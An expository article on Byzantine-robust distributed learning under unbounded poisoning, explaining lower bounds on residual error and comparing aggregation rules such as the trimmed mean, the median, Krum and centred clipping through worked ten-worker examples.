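# Lower Bounds and Optimal Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning under Unbounded Poisoning

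## What is an unbounded poisoning attack, and which error do the lower bounds measure?

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many computers at once. A central server holds the model, and each of the other computers, called workers, holds its own part of the training data. The workers may be machines in a single data centre, or they may be phones or hospitals whose owners want a shared model but will not hand over their records. The second case is usually called federated learning.

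The server receives only the workers' messages, and some of these may be wrong because a disk failed, a program has a bug, someone tampered with the records, or an attacker controls the machine. Computer scientists call such a machine Byzantine, after an article by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send false messages. Researchers have since proposed many aggregation rules (the functions a server uses to combine the workers' messages) whose output a few bad inputs can shift only by a limited amount. A lower bound is a proof that no method can guarantee an error below a certain size. An aggregation rule is optimal when its guaranteed error matches such a bound up to a constant factor. The remaining error depends mostly on the share of bad workers and on how much the good ones differ from each other.

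### One round of training

There are n workers. At most f are poisoned, meaning that an attacker controls their data or their messages, and the rest are honest. The poisoned share is δ = f/n, and the server does not know which workers are poisoned. The model is a list of numbers θ, and each worker i has a loss Qᵢ(θ), which measures how badly the model fits that worker's data on average. One round of distributed gradient descent goes as follows.

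1. The server sends the current model θₜ to all workers.
2. Each honest worker computes the gradient of its loss at θₜ, the vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and sends it back. A poisoned worker may send something else.
3. The server combines the n vectors g₁, …, gₙ into one vector with an aggregation rule R.
4. The server takes a step the other way: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ·R(g₁, …, gₙ), where γ is the step size.

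In practice, a worker usually computes the gradient on a small random sample of its data. It often sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, instead of the latest one.

The usual choice for R is the mean, but a single poisoned worker can ruin it. Suppose that the model is one number and that there are ten workers. Nine honest workers send a gradient of 1, and the poisoned worker sends −1000. The mean is (9 − 1000)/10 = −99.1, so the server takes a step about a hundred times too long in the wrong direction. The attacker can make the mean equal any value v by sending 10v − 9; for a mean of −5, that is −59. Weighting the workers unequally does not help, because the attacker can still choose the result unless the poisoned worker's weight is zero. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no update rule that is a linear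 combination of the workers' vectors tolerates even one Byzantine worker.

The median of the same ten numbers is 1. To take the median of vectors, the server sorts the values in each coordinate separately and picks the middle one, or the midpoint of the middle two. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean is similar. In each coordinate, the server drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. With f = 1, it drops the −1000 and one of the 1s, and again gets 1.

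Both rules are exactly right here only because the honest workers agree. Suppose instead that the nine honest gradients are 1 through 9, with an average of 5. If the poisoned worker sends −1000, the median and the trimmed mean are both 4.5, and they stay at 4.5 if it sends minus one million. The attacker can still do some damage, but only a limited amount, which depends on the spread of the honest values. In this example, the squared distance from the honest average is 0.25 and the variance of the honest values is about 6.67, a ratio of roughly 0.04. The largest such ratio over all possible inputs is essentially the rule's robustness coefficient κ.

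### What the attacker may do

The theory distinguishes two kinds of attack. In model poisoning, a poisoned worker may send any vector. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, also assume that attackers may collude and know the state of every other worker. In data poisoning, the worker runs the prescribed program, but on corrupted data. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of an organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' mail while hostile users mark spam as legitimate.

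Model poisoning includes data poisoning as a special case, since a worker that can send any vector can send the gradient of a corrupted dataset. Data poisoning is more restricted because the vector must be the gradient of some data at the current model. This vector changes from round to round as the model changes, and the attacker does not freely choose how.

A lower bound on the error under data poisoning also holds under model poisoning, because a model-poisoning attacker can do everything a data-poisoning attacker can. Upper bounds carry over in the other direction, since a method that withstands arbitrary vectors also withstands the gradients of arbitrary data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) base their whole comparison on this in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, using a lower bound for the weaker attacker and an upper bound for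 the stronger one.

Here, an attack is unbounded when the theory assumes no limit on how far a poisoned worker's vector may lie from the average of the honest vectors. Model poisoning is unbounded by definition, and data poisoning can be too. For example, the squared-error loss ½(θ − x)² for a data point x has gradient θ − x. With the model at θ = 0, a worker whose only data point is the false value x = 1000 correctly computes a gradient of −1000, the same number as in the example above, and the attacker can choose a larger x. Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier optimality results for both model and data poisoning concern unbounded attacks. They cap the distance in their own analysis, which changes the conclusions.

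An unbounded attacker can submit values of any size, but the most harmful ones are often modest, because any sensible rule discards a value of minus one million. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the strongest known attacks when workers have identical data add a small, consistent bias in every round. This bias is hard to detect in any single round, but it accumulates until training fails.

The attacker must be limited to fewer than half of the workers (f < n/2). If half are poisoned, they can behave exactly like a second group of honest workers with different data, and the server has no majority to follow. Farhadkhani and colleagues treat that case as trivial because the attacker can then make the error arbitrarily large.

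### Two measures of the learning error

Training without attackers aims at the lowest average loss over all n workers. With attackers that target makes no sense, because the loss of a poisoned worker may be anything. The literature therefore takes as its target the honest average loss

Q(θ) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ Qᵢ(θ), with the sum over the honest workers only.

The server cannot evaluate this function, since it does not know whom to include. The function serves as a yardstick for the analysis.

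Theorists measure the learning error in two ways. One is the excess loss Q(θ̂) − Q*, where θ̂ is the model that training returns and Q* is the minimum of Q. The other is the squared norm of the gradient, ‖∇Q(θ̂)‖², which is a weaker measure because it is zero at maxima and saddle points as well as at minima. Researchers use it for neural networks because finding the global minimum of a non-convex loss is computationally intractable in general, as Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) remark in *Fixing by Mixing*.

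Three conditions on the shape of the loss connect the two measures. The quadratic Q(θ) = (a/2)(θ − c)², a parabola with its lowest point at θ = c and slope a(θ − c), illustrates all three.

Smoothness with constant L is a cap on how fast the slope may change: moving the model by a distance d changes the gradient by at most L·d. For the parabola, L = a. Strong convexity with constant μ is a floor under the curvature. The loss must curve upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with a = μ, which gives it a single lowest point. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, or PL condition, asks for less. It requires only that the slope be steep wherever the loss is high:

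‖∇Q(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(Q(θ) − Q*).

With a = 2 and the model 3 units from the bottom, the parabola has a loss of 9 and a slope of 6. The squared slope is 36 = 2·2·9, so the parabola meets the condition with equality when μ = a. A straight valley with a parabolic cross-section also satisfies PL, but it is not strongly convex because it has a whole line of lowest points. Some non-convex losses satisfy PL too.

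For a loss that is both L-smooth and μ-PL, the excess loss lies between ‖∇Q‖²/(2L) and ‖∇Q‖²/(2μ). This is why the literature states the same limit sometimes for the excess loss and sometimes for the squared gradient norm. Karimireddy and colleagues state theirs for both, with μ in the denominator only for the excess loss. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, use the gradient norm without squaring it, so square roots appear throughout their bounds.

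Shi and colleagues also split the error into a part that shrinks as training goes on and a part that never does. The guarantee that Allouah and colleagues prove in *Fixing by Mixing* for gradient descent with exact gradients makes the split visible. After T rounds with step size 1/L,

‖∇Q(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κζ² + 4L(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/T.

The second term is the error from stopping early, and it goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The term 4κζ² is the error that remains, and the lower bounds concern this residual error.

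Both measures are averages over the honest workers' data, so they do not capture all harm. For example, a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only on a few chosen inputs may barely change the average loss. Karimireddy and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from consideration.

### Why honest workers differ

The ζ² in that guarantee bounds heterogeneity, which is how much the honest workers' true gradients differ. At every model θ, the average of ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q(θ)‖² over honest workers is at most ζ². (Several papers write G² for the same quantity.) Gradient noise, σ², bounds the variance of the gradient that one worker computes from a randomly drawn data point, around that worker's true gradient ∇Qᵢ(θ).

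Splitting the same data among the honest workers in two ways shows the difference between σ² and ζ². The loss is again the squared error, and the pooled data is half −1s and half +1s. If every honest worker holds an even mix, all the true gradients equal θ, so ζ² = 0. A gradient from a single random data point differs from θ by 1, so σ² = 1. If instead half of the honest workers hold only −1s and the rest only +1s, each worker computes the same gradient whichever data point it draws, so σ² = 0. The workers' gradients are then θ + 1 and θ − 1, each at distance 1 from the average, so ζ² = 1.

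Averaging reduces noise in the gradients. If each worker with an even mix of data draws 100 data points, the variance of its gradient falls to 0.01, and momentum has a similar effect by averaging over rounds. Neither helps with workers that hold only one kind of data, whose gradients are already exact and differ from the others because their data is different. The server can't tell an honest worker with unusual data from a poisoned one, so the residual error depends much more on heterogeneity than on noise.

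Requiring ζ² to hold at every θ is a demanding assumption. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues show in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that even ordinary least-squares regression can violate it, and they let the disagreement grow with the gradient at a rate B.

### What "optimal up to a constant" leaves open

An upper bound guarantees that a particular method's error is at most a given value on every problem that meets the assumptions. A lower bound shows that for every method in some class, there is a problem meeting the same assumptions on which the error is at least a given value. When the two bounds match up to a constant factor, the method is order-optimal, and no other method in the class can improve on its guarantee by more than that factor.

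O(x) means at most a constant times x, Ω(x) means at least a constant times x, and Θ(x) means both. A tilde over the letter means the bound also ignores logarithmic factors.

The constant factor between the lower bound and a method's guaranteed error can be large. For the excess loss, Allouah and colleagues give a lower bound with an explicit constant in *Robust Distributed Learning*. When B = 0, it is (1/(8μ))·(f/(n − 2f))·ζ², or about 0.016·ζ²/μ for ten workers and one attacker. The trimmed-mean method of Farhadkhani and colleagues has a guaranteed residual error of 9λζ²/(2μ), with λ = (6f/(n − 2f))·(1 + f/(n − 2f)), or about 3.8·ζ²/μ for the same ten workers. The two differ by a factor of 243, but the method is still order-optimal. The match establishes how the error scales, with both figures falling by about half when a small poisoned share is halved. It does not show that the trimmed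 mean is nearly the best rule for a given system.

Some papers write the dependence on the attackers as f/n and others as f/(n − 2f). When at most a quarter of the workers are poisoned, the second expression is at most twice the first. As the poisoned fraction approaches one half, f/(n − 2f) grows without limit while f/n stays below 1/2, so Farhadkhani and colleagues claim matching bounds only when n ≥ (2 + ν)f for some fixed ν > 0.

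### Three claims that all go by the name of lower bound

Lower bounds in this field limit different things, but papers compare them as if they all limited the same thing. A good deal of confusion about which rule is "optimal" comes from treating three separate claims as one.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove the broadest lower bound: for any optimisation algorithm, there are honest workers' losses on which its squared gradient norm is at least of order δζ². This holds even if the server remembers earlier rounds, runs forever, or uses no aggregation rule. The corresponding theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues covers a slightly narrower class, in which workers compute gradients from sampled data points for a fixed number of rounds, but the server may still use their messages in any way. Calling a training method order-optimal without qualification requires a bound of this type.

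One lower bound applies to every aggregation rule but covers only a single round. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues show that no rule has a robustness coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/8 when one of ten workers is an attacker. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) restate this limit for the smallest coefficient that is valid for a given rule. So for every rule, there is some set of vectors on which its output misses the honest average by a certain margin. This does not directly imply that training must end with an error, because such vectors might never arise in training, and a server can use the history of past rounds, which a one-round rule ignores.

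Other lower bounds apply to the worst rule that satisfies a definition. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) assume only that a rule's coefficient is at most κ. They construct an artificial rule that meets this condition but makes an error in every round, within the permitted amount, so that the errors add up to a steady drift. When B = 0, training with this rule leaves a squared gradient norm of at least order κζ². In their synthetic experiment, no worker is poisoned, and the error comes entirely from the rule.

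Ruan and colleagues prove their bound for an artificial rule, so it does not limit every algorithm, although they call it strictly stronger than the bound that does, and tighter when κ is much larger than f/(n − 2f). With ten workers, one attacker and a proven guarantee of κ ≤ 1, the artificial rule leaves an error of order ζ², compared with ζ²/10 in the bound on every algorithm. A server can avoid the larger error by switching to a rule with a smaller κ, and a real rule such as the median may well do better than the artificial one with the same κ. Their theorem does show that nobody can derive a better guarantee for this kind of training from the value of κ alone. The lower bounds of Shi and colleagues should be read with the same caution, because they also contain a coefficient that describes the aggregation rule.

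## Why can no training method remove the error completely?

Karimireddy and colleagues derive their lower bound from the fact that the server cannot distinguish an honest worker with unusual data from a poisoned one. They describe two situations in which the server receives the same information but the right answers differ, so any model a method returns is wrong in at least one. Farhadkhani and colleagues later adapted the proof into a few lines of arithmetic.

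### One set of data, two right answers

Ten workers each hold a single number x, and the model is a single number θ. The loss is ½(θ − x)², so the best model for any group of workers is the average of their numbers. Workers 1 to 8 hold x = 0, and workers 9 and 10 hold x = 2. The server is given the number of poisoned workers, which is two, but not their identities. The heterogeneity limit is ζ² = 1.

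Suppose first that an attacker has corrupted the data of workers 9 and 10, so their 2s are false. The eight honest workers all hold 0, so the right answer is 0.

Now suppose that the 2s are genuine and that the attacker has poisoned workers 7 and 8 by replacing their data with 0s, so they look like the majority. The eight honest workers hold six 0s and two 2s, so the right answer is (6·0 + 2·2)/8 = 0.5.

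The server receives the same ten streams of gradients either way, so it has to return the same model θ. That model's excess loss is ½θ² if the 2s are false and ½(θ − 0.5)² if they are genuine.

| Model returned | Excess loss if the 2s are false | Excess loss if the 2s are genuine | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median or trimmed mean) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 (midpoint) | 0.03125 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |
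| 0.4 (mean of all ten) | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The best compromise is 0.25. Any move towards one right answer is a move away from the other, so no method can guarantee an excess loss below 0.03125 here. (The mean looks better than the median in this table only because the false values are so mild. An attacker who expected the server to use the mean would choose something much larger than 2.)

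Both situations must satisfy the heterogeneity limit of 1, or the server could rule one out. If the 2s are false, all honest gradients equal θ, so their variance is 0. If the 2s are genuine, six honest gradients equal θ and two equal θ − 2, so their average is θ − 0.5. The squared distance from that average is 0.25 for each of the six and 2.25 for each of the two, so the variance is (6·0.25 + 2·2.25)/8 = 0.75, which is also within the limit.

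This check is also why the attacker gains nothing here from a value like two million. No honest worker could hold such a number under the limit, so the server would identify it as false.

### The general bound

Farhadkhani and colleagues use the loss (μ/4)(θ − x)², which is the loss above when μ = 2. They let n − f workers hold 0 and the other f hold

x = (2ζ/μ)·√((n − f)/f).

With n = 10, f = 2, μ = 2 and ζ = 1, this is √4 = 2. If the f unusual workers are poisoned, the right answer is 0. If they are honest and f of the workers with 0 are poisoned, the honest group consists of n − 2f zeros and f copies of x, and the right answer is

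d = x·f/(n − f) = (2ζ/μ)·√(f/(n − f)).

The variance of the honest gradients in that second situation comes to ζ²·(n − 2f)/(n − f), which never exceeds ζ². The best compromise lies halfway, at d/2, and its excess loss in either situation is

(μ/4)·(d/2)² = f/(n − f) · ζ²/(4μ).

For the ten workers, the bound is (2/8)·(1/8) = 0.03125, as in the table. When fewer than half of the workers are poisoned, f/(n − f) lies between δ and 2δ, so the bound is of order δζ²/μ. The squared gradient at the midpoint is f/(n − f)·ζ²/4, or 0.0625 in the example. It does not depend on μ, because a flatter loss moves the two right answers just far enough apart to keep the slope at the midpoint the same.

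The constant 1/4 in the bound on the excess loss should be 1/8. A loss of (μ/4)(θ − x)² has curvature μ/2, which is half of what strong convexity with constant μ requires. With a curvature of exactly μ, the same argument gives 1/8. Karimireddy and colleagues also print 1/4, but the last step of their calculation for the loss drops a factor of ½, and restoring it gives 1/8. This agrees with the 1/(8μ) in the bound of Allouah and colleagues. The correction doesn't change the order of the bound.

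### The cost of guarding against attackers who may not exist

The original pair of situations, in Karimireddy and colleagues' proof, differs from the later pair in that one of the situations involves no poisoning. In that situation, a share δ of the workers has different data, and the right answer takes all n workers into account. In the other, those same workers are attackers who imitate that data. With ten workers, δ = 0.2, ζ = 1 and curvature 1, the right answers are about 0.447 and 0, and their midpoint has an excess loss of 0.025 in either situation.

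So a server that must protect against two attackers may have to accept an error even when there are none. If it returned 0.447, it would be exactly right with no attackers, but its excess loss would be 0.1 if the two workers were attackers. Some error remains unavoidable even when the server knows how many workers are poisoned. In the version by Farhadkhani and colleagues, exactly f workers are poisoned in both situations, and the server can know f.

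Karimireddy and colleagues also tested both situations on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In the first, 20 honest workers held different, unbalanced parts of the data, and there were no attackers. Plain averaging reached a test accuracy of 98.75%, while the coordinate-wise median reached 80.36%. They attribute such losses to rules under which the model learns only the two or three most common digits.

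In the second experiment, 5 of 25 workers were attackers who all copied one honest worker. No filter can catch them, because their messages are identical to an honest worker's. The median fell from 90.80% when the workers held similar data to 64.27% when their data differed.

These losses are much larger than the lower bound requires. A different rule, centred clipping, reached 98.78% in the first experiment and 91.53% in the second. It limits how far each vector may lie from a starting guess. Most of the damage therefore came from the particular rules used, but the experiments do show that the confusion in the proof also arises with real data.

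### A harsher arrangement of the same ten workers

The proof uses only one pair of situations that a method can confuse, and a worse pair exists. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, consider every group of n − f workers and every subgroup of at least n − 2f of them. They define ε as the largest distance between the best model for a group and the best model for one of its subgroups. They prove that no deterministic method can guarantee a model closer than ε to the honest workers' best model, and that a distance of 2ε is achievable.

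With ten workers, the best model is 0.5 for the six 0s and two 2s together, and 0 for the six 0s alone, so ε = 0.5. This is twice the distance of 0.25 in the first example.

The difference arises because the poisoned workers need not imitate the majority. Suppose six workers hold 0, two hold 2 and two hold −2. Either the 2s or the −2s could be false. The right answer is −0.5 if the 2s are false and 0.5 if the −2s are. The variance of the honest gradients is 0.75 in both cases, within the heterogeneity limit of 1. The best compromise is now 0, which misses the right answer by 0.5 and has an excess loss of 0.125.

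This is four times the earlier figure. The median's worst result in the first row of the table, also 0.125, is therefore better than it may have seemed, because no method can guarantee less than that for every set of ten workers within the limit.

### Why the limit is half of the workers

With five poisoned workers out of ten, the same argument rules out any guarantee. Suppose workers 1 to 5 hold 0 and workers 6 to 10 hold some number M. Either group could be the honest one. All workers within a group hold the same number, so the variance among honest workers is 0 in both cases, and a limit on heterogeneity doesn't restrict M. The best compromise is M/2, which has an excess loss of M²/8. This loss is 0.5 for M = 2 and 500,000 for M = 2,000, and the attacker can increase it without limit by raising M.

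This is why the breakdown point, the smallest poisoned share at which no method can guarantee a finite error, is at most one half. Farhadkhani and colleagues credit this result to Liu and colleagues. Allouah and colleagues call one half the classical value and show that the breakdown point is lower when disagreement among honest workers can grow with the gradient.

When fewer than half of the workers are poisoned, any two groups that could be the honest one share at least n − 2f workers, where n is the total number of workers and f is the number poisoned. With two poisoned workers out of ten, for example, two candidate groups of eight share at least six. The shared workers are honest whichever group is the honest one, and the heterogeneity limit restricts how much the rest of the group can differ from them. As f approaches n/2, the groups can share fewer workers, and the remaining workers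 can differ more from the shared ones without breaking the limit.

The bound with f/(n − f) does not capture this effect because its unusual workers do not use the whole heterogeneity allowance. In the example, their variance was 0.75 and the limit was 1. Moving them from 2 to about 2.31 raises the variance to the limit and the excess loss at the midpoint from 0.03125 to about 0.042. In general, using the full allowance replaces f/(n − f) with f/(n − 2f), the form that Allouah and colleagues prove. The following values are for ten workers with ζ = 1 and curvature 1.

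| Poisoned workers | Bound with f/(n − f) | Bound with f/(n − 2f) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.125 | no finite value |

With one or two attackers, the choice of column makes little difference. With four, the simpler formula is too low by a factor of three, and with five it gives a finite number even though no finite guarantee exists.

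### Why some authors write δζ² and others δ²ξ²

Peng and colleagues state a lower bound of order δ²·min{A², ξ²} on the squared gradient norm. A limits how far a poisoned worker's gradient may lie from the honest average, and ξ, the maximum heterogeneity, is the largest distance of any honest worker's gradient from that average. When the attack is unbounded, the bound is of order δ²ξ². Peng and colleagues describe the earlier bounds as comparable to their own, although δ²ξ² looks much smaller than the δζ² of Karimireddy and colleagues, since a share of 0.01 becomes 0.0001 when squared.

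The ten workers show how both can be right. When the 2s are genuine, the honest average differs from 0 by 0.5, or 0.25 when squared. The average squared distance of an honest gradient from the honest average is 0.75, and the largest distance is 1.5. With f/(n − 2f) = 1/3, the squared shift can be written in two ways:

0.25 = (1/3)·0.75 = (1/3)²·1.5².

The first expression uses the average disagreement, ζ², and the second uses the maximum, ξ². When δ is small, f/(n − 2f) is close to δ, so the two expressions become about δζ² and δ²ξ². In this construction, only about δn honest workers are unusual. Averaging therefore multiplies their squared distance by roughly δ, which makes ζ² about δξ² and the two expressions about equal.

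The choice between ζ and ξ affects how quickly the bound falls as the poisoned share shrinks. If the share drops from 10% to 1% while ζ stays at 1, the unusual minority becomes smaller, but its distance from the majority may grow from 3.2 to about 10, and the bound falls by a factor of about 10. If ξ is fixed instead, the minority cannot move further away, and the bound falls by a factor of about 100.

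The guarantee of order δ²ξ² and the lower bound of order δζ² apply to different collections of problems, so a method with that guarantee does not beat the bound. Suppose half of the honest workers' gradients lie 1 above their average and half lie 1 below it. Then ζ and ξ are both 1. Knowing only that ζ = 1 leaves open the possibility that a few honest workers' gradients lie very far from the rest. Knowing that ξ = 1 as well rules this out, which makes a smaller error possible.

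### Which methods the proof covers

The bound applies to every training method, however long it runs, because the argument does not depend on how the server arrives at its model. Even if the server had all ten data points, it could not determine which two are false.

Random choices do not get around the bound. For every θ, the excess losses in the first example add up to at least 0.0625:

½θ² + ½(θ − 0.5)² ≥ 0.0625.

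This holds for each possible output, so it also holds on average over random outputs. The expected excess loss must therefore be at least 0.03125 in one of the two situations. Tossing a coin between the two right answers is worse than choosing the midpoint, because the server is exactly right half the time and has an excess loss of 0.125 the other half, which averages to 0.0625.

The proof uses a model with one parameter, but it applies to models of any size. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that the same example can be placed along one direction of a larger parameter space. The workers then agree in every other direction, so the squared distances are unchanged, and the number of parameters does not appear in the bound.

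The only restriction Peng and colleagues need is that a method be identity-invariant, meaning that its output does not depend on which of the given losses belong to honest workers. This excludes only a server that has the honest workers' identities in advance. They contrast this with an earlier lower bound from 2021, which covers only methods that ignore the order of the workers' messages within each round. That bound does not apply to methods with momentum, because a worker's running average links its messages from one round to the next. The two-situation argument does apply to them, since workers 9 and 10 can be the same machines throughout and their history is equally consistent with both explanations.

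*Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) studies Muon, a new optimiser that replaces the matrix of averaged momentum with an orthogonal one before each step. The paper's guarantees still include an error from heterogeneity that more training does not remove, and they assume that fewer than half of the workers are poisoned.

### When this bound vanishes

When ζ = 0, the bound is zero, and the server can remove the error if workers compute exact gradients. All honest workers then send the same vector in every round. Since they are in the majority, the server can use whichever vector more than half of the workers send, and training proceeds as if there were no attackers. This method fails when workers estimate gradients from random samples, because honest workers' gradients then differ, but longer training can average out that noise.

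An exact answer does not require identical gradients. Liu and colleagues generalise an earlier result that an exact answer is possible if and only if the workers' losses have a property called 2f-redundancy. This property means that ε is zero in the comparison of groups above, so leaving up to f workers out of any group of n − f does not change the best model. Suppose half of the workers have the loss ½(θ − 3)² and the other half have (θ − 3)². Their gradients differ by a factor of two everywhere except at θ = 3, but every group has its lowest average loss at 3, so an attacker who imitates either kind of worker cannot move the answer.

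The server cannot resolve a disagreement among workers about which model is best. Liu and colleagues note that redundancy holds when all workers draw their data from the same distribution, but that this is rare in practice. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid their own lower bound in a related way, by assuming that the honest workers' disagreement shrinks to zero as the gradient of their average loss does. They argue that this is realistic for models with enough parameters to fit every worker's data at once.

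## Which aggregation rules come closest to the honest average?

Methods that get near the lower bound usually use an aggregation rule whose output stays close to the honest average in every round, whatever the poisoned workers send. The robustness coefficient κ measures how far the output can stray from that average. It differs considerably among the common rules. As the poisoned share shrinks, the trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero, while the median's does not.

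### The coefficient and its limit

Take n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f of them. Write m(S) for the group's average and V(S) for its variance, which is the average squared distance of its members from m(S). In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues call a rule R (f, κ)-robust if

‖R(x₁, …, xₙ) − m(S)‖² ≤ κ · V(S)

for every choice of vectors and every such group. The honest workers form one of these groups. The server does not know which one, so the inequality has to hold for all of them.

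The proof that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f) uses only 0s and 1s. Suppose that two of ten workers are poisoned and that the server receives eight 0s and two 1s. The honest group could be the eight 0s. Their variance is 0, so a rule with any finite κ must return exactly 0. The honest group could also be six of the 0s and both 1s, which have an average of 0.25 and a variance of (6·0.0625 + 2·0.5625)/8 = 0.1875. The squared distance from the returned 0 to this average is 0.0625, so κ must be at least 0.0625/0.1875 = 1/3.

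With n − f vectors at 0 and f at 1, the second group has an average of f/(n − f) and a variance of f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Dividing the squared average by the variance gives the limit:

κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

If half or more of the workers are poisoned, the second group can consist of 1s alone, and no finite κ is possible.

This is the two-case argument again, except that the server can no longer choose the midpoint, because the definition demands an exact answer whenever the honest vectors agree. (The limit rises to f̂/(n − f − f̂) if a rule must also be robust for an overestimate f̂ of f, as *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows.)

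### How κ enters the final error

Suppose that the honest workers compute exact gradients and that B = 0, so their disagreement does not grow with the average gradient. The variance of their vectors is then at most ζ² in every round, and the vector Rₜ that the server uses satisfies ‖Rₜ − ∇Q(θₜ)‖² ≤ κζ². For an L-smooth loss and a step size of 1/L, this gives

Q(θₜ₊₁) ≤ Q(θₜ) − (1/(2L)) · (‖∇Q(θₜ)‖² − κζ²).

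The loss is certain to fall as long as the squared gradient exceeds κζ². Below that level, the error in Rₜ may prevent the loss from falling.

Under the PL condition, which Allouah and colleagues use in *Robust Distributed Learning*, each round multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/L and then adds at most κζ²/(2L). After many rounds, the excess loss settles at or below

κζ²/(2μ).

The lower bound on the excess loss is of order (f/n)·ζ²/μ, so a rule with κ of order f/n makes gradient descent order-optimal. With a rule whose κ stays above some constant, the guarantee does not improve when fewer workers are poisoned. (If B is above zero, the guarantee also requires κB² to be below 1.)

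### The trimmed mean reaches the limit

A poisoned value can survive trimming only if it lies between honest values that the rule drops. Allouah and colleagues pair each surviving poisoned value with a dropped honest value that lies at least as far from the honest average. From this they derive the coefficient

κ = (6f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)).

For ten workers and two attackers, this coefficient is 2·(4/3) = 8/3, eight times the limit of 1/3. It has the right order, but as Bareilles and colleagues stress, a published coefficient is only an upper bound on the smallest one that works. For the trimmed mean, a short calculation gives the smallest coefficient.

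Consider one coordinate. Raising a poisoned value can only raise the trimmed mean or leave it unchanged, so the attacker pushes it up the most by sending f enormous values. The rule drops these values and the f smallest honest ones, and returns the average of the n − 2f largest honest values. Let D be the distance of that average above the honest average. The honest deviations add up to zero, so the f dropped honest values must lie on average (n − 2f)·D/f below the honest average. The honest variance is therefore at least

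[(n − 2f)·D² + f·((n − 2f)·D/f)²]/(n − f) = D²·(n − 2f)/f.

So D² is at most f/(n − 2f) times the variance. The same bound holds for pushes in the other direction, and summing over the coordinates gives the same factor for vectors. The trimmed mean's smallest valid coefficient is exactly f/(n − 2f). The extra factor of 8 for the ten workers comes from the proof.

With this value, the guarantee for gradient descent becomes (f/(n − 2f))·ζ²/(2μ), or 1/6 for the ten workers when ζ = μ = 1. No method can guarantee a smaller loss. In the harsher arrangement of ten workers, with six 0s, two 2s and two −2s, a loss of 1/6 is unavoidable once the outer values are widened to ±2.31 to use the whole permitted variance. In general, placing f workers on each side of n − 2f zeros forces a loss equal to the guarantee.

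When gradients are exact and B = 0, gradient descent with the trimmed mean guarantees the smallest possible residual error over all problems with a given ζ², down to the constant factor.

### How the other rules work

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all n vectors. Each vector pulls on it with the same strength regardless of distance, so an attacker gains nothing by moving a vector further out in the same direction. It has no closed-form formula, so servers approximate it by repeating a weighted average a few times. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median.

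Krum scores each vector it receives by summing the squared distances to that vector's nearest neighbours, and returns the vector with the lowest score. The version that Allouah and colleagues analyse counts n − f neighbours, including the vector itself. MultiKrum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores.

Centred clipping starts from a guess v of the honest average. It moves every vector further than a distance τ from v back to that distance, averages all the vectors, and uses this average as the next guess. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, a standard loss in robust statistics that grows quadratically for small distances and linearly for large ones. The paper also proves that centred clipping has a coefficient that stays finite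 up to a poisoned share of one half.

The table gives the proven coefficients. Wang and colleagues list the same formulas for the first four rules as Allouah and colleagues did three years earlier. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives equivalent formulas for the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum.

| Rule | Proven κ | 2 of 10 poisoned | 1 of 100 poisoned |
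|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | (6f/(n − 2f))·(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.67 | 0.062 |
| Median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 | 4.08 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.11 | 4.08 |
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8 | 6.06 |
| Centred clipping | 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))) | 4 | 0.050 |
| Limit for any rule, which the trimmed mean reaches | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | 0.010 |

The figures for centred clipping come with a condition. The theorem sets the radius by

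τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (squared distance from v to the honest average + honest variance),

and the server knows neither of the quantities in the second bracket.

Wang and colleagues also object that centred clipping is biased. Suppose that four honest workers send −1, four send 1, and two attackers send huge positive numbers. Even if the server starts from the correct average of 0, the radius is 2 and each attacker contributes 2, so the first step moves the guess to 0.4. The guess eventually settles at about 0.58, which is a squared error of 1/3. With an honest variance of 1 and two attackers among ten workers, every rule has a squared error at least this large on some input.

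The paper's own rule, which minimises a truncated quadratic loss, ignores vectors beyond the radius and returns 0 in this example. Its proven coefficient is the same as that of centred clipping. Here too, the server has to estimate the radius, which it does from the median and the typical distance from it.

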